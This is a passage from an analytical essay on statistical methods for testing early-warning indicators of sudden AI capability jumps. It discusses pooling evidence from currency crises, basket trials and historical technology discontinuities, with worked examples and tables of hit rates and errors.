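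For AI, the length of the window matters. If reasoning models caused the first jump in September 2024, a nine-month alarm starting then would have ended before Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, while a 24-month alarm would still have been on. If Mythos Preview counts as a jump, the baseline for any proposed indicator with a two-year window is therefore a rule that would have flagged that jump without measuring anything.

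With so few jumps, no indicator can beat the simple rule by a statistically significant margin, as the earlier comparison of two indicators showed. The simple rule is still useful for rejecting indicators. An indicator that catches no more jumps than the rule, with as much alarm time, isn't worth tracking.

### Fewer events and shifting definitions

The methods are easier to apply to AI than the results are. Reinhart and colleagues could rank 15 indicators on 87 currency crises because many countries can each have their own crisis. AI has one frontier, and leading companies adopt each other's advances within months. If jumps continued at about one every two years, 87 of them would take more than 170 years.

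Earthquakes also have a fixed scale. Seismologists may revise a magnitude slightly, but an earthquake of magnitude 8.3 is still a great earthquake if a larger one follows. Whether an event counts as a currency crisis can depend on what happens later. Edison counted a crisis when a measure of pressure on the currency rose more than 2.5 standard deviations above its average for that country. By this definition, Malaysia had five crises in data up to 1995 but only one in data up to 1999, because the 1997 crisis raised the standard deviation so much that the earlier five no longer qualified.

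An AI jump defined by its distance from the usual variation could disappear in the same way. Suppose an index has 60 monthly gains with a standard deviation of 1 point, and one month's gain is 4 points above average. That month is a jump under Edison's rule. If the next month's gain is 20 points above average, the standard deviation rises to about 2.7 points and the threshold to about 7 points above average, so the earlier month no longer counts as a jump. An indicator that had predicted it would lose a hit and gain a false alarm, even though its past alarms were the same.

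Edison also tried a fixed rule, which counts a crisis when a currency loses at least 25% of its value and the fall exceeds the previous year's by at least 10 percentage points. Crises identified by this rule stayed on the list when new data arrived, but the rule missed many in European countries, where currencies moved less. The exchange rate had the best noise-to-signal ratio of the indicators under both definitions. Someone testing AI indicators can make the same check by scoring each indicator on two lists of jumps, one based on a fixed size and one on the usual variation. They can also save a dated copy of both lists before the next jump changes them.

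## Whether pooling adds power or noise

A tester who cannot wait decades for more AI jumps can pool the existing ones with jumps from other technologies, or from separate areas of AI, and treat them all as one sample. Suppose an indicator caught three of five AI jumps, which gives an exact 95% interval of 15% to 95% for its hit rate. If it also caught 24 of 40 jumps in other technologies, the pooled record is 27 of 45, and the interval shrinks to 44% to 74%.

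However, 40 of those 45 jumps have nothing to do with AI. An indicator that caught only one of the five AI jumps and 26 of the other 40 would have the same pooled record and the same interval. An indicator could also pass the random-alarm test without catching any AI jumps. If its alarm is on 35% of the time and it catches 24 of the 40 other jumps, its pooled record is 24 out of 45, and random alarms would do at least as well only about 1% of the time. A government preparing for AI jumps should ignore such an indicator.

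### How different the hit rates can be

Pooling reduces random error but adds bias if the hit rates differ. The mean squared error, which is the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth, combines the two:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

Suppose the true hit rate for AI jumps is 60%. An estimate from five AI jumps is unbiased and has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 / 5 = 0.048, so its typical error is √0.048, or about 22 percentage points. Adding 40 jumps with the same hit rate reduces the typical error to about 7 points.

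If the hit rate elsewhere differs from the AI hit rate by d, the pooled estimate is off by (40/45)·d on average, because 40 of the 45 jumps come from elsewhere. Pooling lowers the mean squared error only if d is less than about 23 points. If the hit rate elsewhere were 30%, for example, the pooled estimate would average 33% and its typical error would be 28 points, which is larger than the error from using the five AI jumps alone.

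The data are too sparse to determine whether the difference is small enough for pooling. The estimated difference between the two hit rates has a standard error of √(0.24/5 + 0.24/40), or 23 points, so its 95% margin of error is about 46 points. Two hit rates that look identical in the record could differ by twice the amount acceptable for pooling. If the true difference were 23 points, an ordinary test would detect it only about one time in six.

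Collecting more jumps doesn't solve the problem. The largest difference in hit rates that is tolerable for pooling is always about one standard error of the estimated difference, while the 95% margin is about two. With 20 AI jumps instead of five, the margin falls to 26 points, but the tolerable difference falls to 13. A tester can therefore show that two hit rates are too far apart to pool, but can never confirm from the same data that they are close enough. To justify pooling, the tester needs knowledge of what causes the jumps, or predictions of new ones.

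### Tests of pooling on financial crises

Most early-warning models for financial crises pool data from many countries, which assumes that the same factors cause crises everywhere. Van den Berg, Candelon and Urbain (2008) question this assumption in *A cautious note on the use of panel models* and suggest grouping similar countries first.

In *Banking Crises in Asia and Latin America*, Davis, Karim and Liadze (2010) compared pooled and separate models on 29 banking crises, nine in Asia and 20 in Latin America. A pooled logit model identified 25% of the crisis years in Asia and raised false alarms in 1% of calm years. A logit model fitted to Asia alone identified 65% of the crisis years but raised false alarms in 11% of calm years. Separate decision trees identified 46% of crisis years in Asia and 14% in Latin America, while a pooled tree identified none.

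Latin American crises dominated the pooled sample, so the pooled model missed patterns specific to Asia. Falling currencies and high real interest rates preceded crises in Asia but had no consistent effect in the Latin American logit model. Davis and colleagues conclude that each region needs its own model. However, they scored every model on the data used to fit it, which favours models with more variables. The Asian logit model used seven variables to explain nine crises, while the pooled model used only three variables.

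In *The Role of Heterogeneity in Early Warning Systems for Sovereign Debt Crises*, Fuertes and Kalotychou (2005) ran the harder test of predicting later crises. Their data covered 96 developing countries and 175 episodes in which a country fell behind on its debts or rescheduled them. Statistical tests on the data used for fitting clearly favoured models that treated countries differently. By one estimate, lasting differences between countries accounted for 63% of the variation that the economic indicators did not explain.

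The ranking reversed in forecasts for the years 1996 to 2000, each made using only the previous 12 years of data. For new defaults, as opposed to continuing ones, the simplest pooled model gave the most accurate probabilities. Models that let each country respond differently to the indicators did worse, often worse than naive rules. When a missed default counted four times as much as a false alarm, a model with separate equations for four regions did best, but its lead over the pooled model was not significant.

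Twelve annual observations are too few to learn how one country differs from the rest, so a pooled model can forecast better even though it wrongly assumes that countries are alike. This result is encouraging for pooling, but Fuertes and Kalotychou worked under favourable conditions. They studied one kind of event and took the same indicators from the same databases for every country.

### Partial pooling

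Partial pooling is a compromise in which each group keeps its own hit rate, but the tester pulls it towards the average of all groups. In a simple version:

estimate = w × own hit rate + (1 − w) × average of all groups

w = s² / (s² + v)

Here s is the standard deviation of the true hit rates across groups, and v is the variance that chance adds to a group's observed rate. A group with many jumps has a small v, so its estimate stays close to its observed rate, and the estimate moves further towards the average as the number of jumps falls.

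The indicator in the invented example caught four of five AI jumps, or 80%. Suppose its average hit rate across several technologies is 50%, which makes v about 0.25/5 = 0.05.

| Spread between groups | Weight on AI's own record | Estimated AI hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0% | 50% |
| 10 points | 17% | 55% |
| 20 points | 44% | 63% |
| 30 points | 64% | 69% |

The estimate depends heavily on the spread, which is hard to measure with few groups. Suppose a tester has four technologies, knows each one's hit rate exactly, and finds a spread of 20 points. If hit rates follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true spread is 11 to 75 points, and the AI estimate could be anywhere from 56% to 78%. With 20 technologies, the interval for the spread would be 15 to 29 points. In practice, the tester doesn't know the hit rates exactly, so the uncertainty is greater. The estimated spread can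 also be zero by chance, which turns partial pooling into full pooling.

Cancer researchers face this problem in basket trials, which test one drug on several cancers that share a mutation. There may be only one or two dozen patients with each cancer. The shared mutation is a reason to expect similar results across cancers, but the results can differ widely. In a basket trial of vemurafenib, a melanoma drug, about four in ten lung cancers with the target mutation shrank substantially, but hardly any colorectal cancers did, because colorectal tumours can get around the drug by activating another growth signal. Full pooling would have understated the drug's effect on lung cancer and overstated its effect on colorectal cancer.

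Researchers in a basket trial at least give every group the same drug and measure tumours the same way. The reason for pooling vemurafenib results was also stronger than any reason for pooling AI with bridges, yet the results still differed widely between groups. The country-specific models that forecast debt crises poorly were also mostly a form of partial pooling, so the method doesn't guarantee good predictions.

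A tester with few groups can avoid estimating the spread by fixing a discount in advance. Suppose each jump from another technology counts as a tenth of an AI jump, so that 40 count as four, much as the priors described earlier counted as a set number of jumps. The table shows the typical error in percentage points when the true AI hit rate is 60%.

| True hit rate elsewhere | AI jumps only | Full pooling | Other jumps count a tenth |
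|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22 | 7 | 13 |
| 50% | 22 | 12 | 13 |
| 40% | 22 | 19 | 15 |
| 30% | 22 | 28 | 18 |
| 20% | 22 | 36 | 22 |

The discount reduces precision somewhat when the hit rates are equal, but it does no harm until they differ by about 40 percentage points. That is a good tradeoff for a tester who has five AI jumps and little idea how similar the others are.

### Pooling across areas of AI

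Jumps in different areas of AI seem more relevant to one another than to jumps in bridge building. Modern language models, image generators and game-playing systems all depend on training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), which testers can measure in the same unit for each. But a single new method can cause jumps in several areas, and such jumps provide less evidence than independent ones.

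Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size:

effective number of jumps = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of jumps, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If ρ is 0, a hit on one jump gives no information about the others. If ρ is 1, the indicator catches either all the jumps in a group or none of them. With 30 jumps in groups of five and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of jumps is 30/3 = 10. For an indicator with a 60% hit rate and 35% alarm time, the drop from 30 to 10 lowers the power of the random-alarm test from about 80% to about 38%.

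Adding more jumps to the same groups soon stops helping, so a single jump with a new cause adds more information than many further measurements of an old one. If jumps within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the group can never count as more than two independent jumps, and six such groups can never count as more than 12, even with hundreds of benchmarks.

Suppose three new training methods each cause jumps in five areas of AI. The list has 15 jumps, but if jumps from the same method have a correlation of 0.5, they count as only five independent jumps. One advance can affect several areas, as reasoning models did when they sped up progress on several metrics at once. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI. It would be close to 1 for an indicator that covers the whole field, such as total spending, if a new method reached every area in the same month. It would be lower if each area had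 its own indicator and its jumps came at different times.

A tester could look for more independent jumps in older areas of AI. AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in chess, but *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) mentions that chess programs were four years ahead of their trend in 2008. That would count as a jump if the threshold were a few months. Its cause was probably unrelated to reasoning models, which makes it more independent. But the leading chess programs then relied on hand-designed search rather than on training large neural networks, so an indicator based on training compute would have nothing to measure.

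Even where the indicator exists in every area, the same threshold may not work in all of them. Howe found that thresholds failed to transfer between training tasks. A tester can instead set each area's threshold at the same percentile of the indicator's history in that area, as Kaminsky and colleagues did for countries.

### Jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts assembled one of the largest collections of technological jumps, covering 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to explosives. It contains 88 discontinuities of at least ten years' progress, which came from only 63 separate events. Columbus's second voyage, for example, appears in the trends for how fast passengers, messages and military payloads could cross the Atlantic. Anyone can define more trends like these, so Grace considers the number of events more meaningful than the number of discontinuities.

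Even 63 overstates the independent evidence. If the events were spread evenly over the 21 areas, with a correlation of 0.5 within each, they would count as about 32 independent jumps. But they are concentrated in a few areas, which lowers the figure further. For example, four of the ten largest and clearest events come from the three transatlantic trends.

Pooling may also mix kinds of measurement that jump at different rates. AI Impacts found discontinuities in 13 of 16 trends (81%) for product features, which are desirable qualities that are not a product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, but in only two of six trends (33%) for product performance, such as the amount of cotton a person can clean in a day. If the two kinds of trend were equally prone to jumps, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about 5% of the time, so it may be luck. If the gap is real,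 it is a reason not to pool, because 73 of the 88 discontinuities come from product features, whereas a broad index of AI capability is closer to a measure of performance.

Some of the jumps also depend on the assumed trend. British warship tonnage had 11 discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 if the baseline is linear or exponential growth, but none if it is a hyperbolic curve. Pooling would add all 11 to the sample, which would then depend on the choice of curve.

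### How the choice of trends biases the results

AI Impacts (2019) gathered around ninety suggested discontinuities through personal contacts, online questions and a cash bounty, and by searching for images of abrupt graphs. It deliberately looked for jumps and followed no formal procedure for choosing cases. This was a sensible way to learn how jumps happen, but it makes them look more common than they are.

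A collection that over-represents technologies with jumps would also understate the share of alarms that are false. In an invented example, ten of 100 technologies have a jump, and an indicator gives an alarm in eight of those ten and in 18 of the 90 without a jump. In the full set, 18 of the 26 alarms, or 69%, are false. A collection that keeps all ten technologies with jumps but only ten typical technologies without one would contain eight correct alarms and two false ones, so only 20% would be false.

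The trends without jumps in the collection aren't typical either. The researchers examined cases such as penicillin's effect on syphilis deaths and the firing rate of breech-loading rifles because a jump seemed plausible. An indicator might rise there for the same reasons people suspected a jump, which would exaggerate its false-alarm rate. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

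A less selective survey took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and found big discontinuities in 12 (24%, with an exact 95% interval of 13% to 38%). One person judged them, mostly from encyclopedia articles, and expected that some of the jumps weren't real. That person guessed that about four of the 12, or 8% of the 50 technologies, would meet AI Impacts' standard for large and clear discontinuities. In AI Impacts' own collection, 32% of trends met it. The difference gives a rough idea of how much the selection of trends matters.

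These percentages measure only how common jumps are, and interpreting an alarm takes other numbers too. They are also a poor guide to AI, because the survey counted much rarer and larger events than the jumps a government wants to be warned about. For technologies that had a big discontinuity, the survey's dates suggest a chance of about 1% a year, or 0.75% in nine months. An alarm from the invented indicator multiplies the odds of a jump by four, which would raise that chance to only 3%. In the invented record, where jumps came every three years, the same alarm raised the chance to 57%.

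### Whether the same indicator exists elsewhere

AI Impacts and the Wikipedia survey recorded jumps but not the indicators that might have preceded them. To score an AI indicator on those jumps, a tester would need its past values for each technology, and most AI indicators have none. For example, training compute has no counterpart in the history of bridge spans. Since telegraphs did not help design later telegraphs, their history also has no counterpart to the share of AI research done by AI systems.

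Patents offer one measure that exists for nearly every modern technology. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, sorted 97% of American patents into 1,757 technologies. They used how central each technology's patents are in the patent citation network to estimate how fast it improves. The estimates range from 1.9% a year for a type of skin treatment that includes hair removal to 228.8% a year for software that manages computer networks.

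This shows that an indicator can cover many technologies, but this one was designed to estimate a steady long-term rate, not to warn of a sudden change. Testing it as a warning would also require dates for the jumps. Singh and colleagues note that reliable long-term performance data exist for only about 30 technologies, which account for less than 15% of patents, and that researchers have rarely measured long-term performance in software. A tester could calculate the indicator for hundreds of technologies without knowing whether any had jumped.

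Where earlier jumps had warning signs, the signs differed from case to case. The intercontinental missile could carry a weapon across the Atlantic at about 10,000 knots, when the fastest aircraft in the series flew at 288. Grace argues that people could have predicted this. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, and an unpowered missile can't cross the ocean unless it travels at thousands of knots, so the speed record had to jump once rockets had enough range.

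Other jumps had no such build-up. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer thought a giant ship was a good idea. The Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells 25 miles high; the previous known record was about one mile. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time, but nobody had wanted one enough to accept its poor accuracy and small shells. An indicator that tracked rocket range would have been useful before the missile but irrelevant to the ship and the gun.

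The missile does suggest a more general indicator, which is how close a fast-improving technology is to the minimum it needs to do a job at all. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, fits the same pattern. Aeroplanes improved for years without affecting the speed record for crossing the ocean, and when they had the range, they crossed about four times as fast as the best liner. An AI version might track how close AI agents are to being reliable enough to work unsupervised. A tester could pool jumps of this type, but would have to define the type without looking at which jumps the indicator caught.

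A jump can itself be an indicator, and a tester can measure it in any trend. Grace found sharp changes in the pace of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. If the pattern is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress will follow. But Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking, and part of the pattern may come from comparing a new, faster pace with the old trend, the problem described earlier for AI records.

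### What pooling achieved for technology trends

Pooling has worked well for the related question of how far technologies deviate from their trends. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses cost records for 53 technologies, selected from 66 because their costs were clearly falling. Many of the records were only 15 or 20 years long, too short to test a forecasting method on one technology at a time.

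They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a constant amount each year plus a random shock. They then pretended to be at various dates in the past, estimated the trend from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

The errors were not directly comparable, because some technologies are much more volatile than others. The cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2% a year with little variation, so a 10% fall would have been extraordinary. For transistors, whose cost fell by about 40% in an average year, it would have been a disappointment. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by the technology's own volatility. The expected squared error is then the same for every technology:

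expected squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

Here m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend, and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term comes from random shocks that accumulate over time. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimated trend, which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. With five yearly changes, the expected squared error is 2.4 after one year and 60 after ten.

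The real squared errors grew over time as predicted but were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond could explain this by letting part of each shock carry over into the following year. They couldn't reliably estimate the size of this carryover for individual technologies, so they used one value for all of them but kept a separate trend and volatility for each. They describe this as accepting some bias in return for less variance, which is the same trade-off as in pooling hit rates.

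The result was a range of error that had been tested on many technologies and could be applied to a single one. Using data up to 2013, they calculated a probability of about 5% that solar panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. No one could have checked whether such a range was reliable using data on solar panels alone.

The number of forecasts greatly overstates the amount of evidence, because many forecasts cover overlapping years and long records produce far more of them than short ones. The 79-year record for milk accounts for 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or a fifth. Farmer and Lafond dealt with the overlap by simulating the full set of records many times, with the same lengths and forecasting procedure, to see how much the errors would vary by chance. They also found similar results when they weighted every technology equally.

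Farmer and Lafond's success does not carry over to hit rates, because each technology provides information about its trend every year but may have only one jump or none. They did not model sudden changes of trend, though such changes added to the errors they measured, and they had no warning indicator to test. Their method could still help compile the list of jumps. A tester could use pooled errors to decide how large a departure from the trend is unusual for a technology as volatile as AI, and then score the indicator on AI jumps only.

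### When pooling helps

Pooling is safest for quantities on which every group has plenty of data, such as ordinary variation around a trend. False alarms in quiet periods may also be suitable for pooling if the indicator behaves similarly across groups during those periods. Pooling either can make a test of an AI indicator more precise without assuming that jumps in bridges and AI systems have the same causes.

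Pooling hit rates requires more. The tester must be able to measure the same indicator in each group and set its threshold by the same rule. Before anyone scores the alarms, the tester should also write down a reason to expect similar causes across the groups. The sample must include quiet cases that weren't picked because they looked likely to jump, and the tester should count causes rather than benchmarks. For most proposed AI indicators, no other technology meets the first requirement. Other areas of AI sometimes do, but their jumps are likely to share causes.

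When the requirements hold and there are few groups, a fixed discount is safer than full pooling. The tester should publish the AI record next to the pooled one so readers can see whether the indicator caught any AI jumps.

A tester can also try pooling on groups with many jumps before applying it to AI, by leaving out one group at a time, predicting its hit rate from the others, and comparing the prediction with the group's actual record. Some of the error will be due to chance, since even a hit rate based on ten jumps is typically off by about 15 percentage points. But if predictions for ships and bridges are usually off by 40 points, there is little reason to trust the method for AI.
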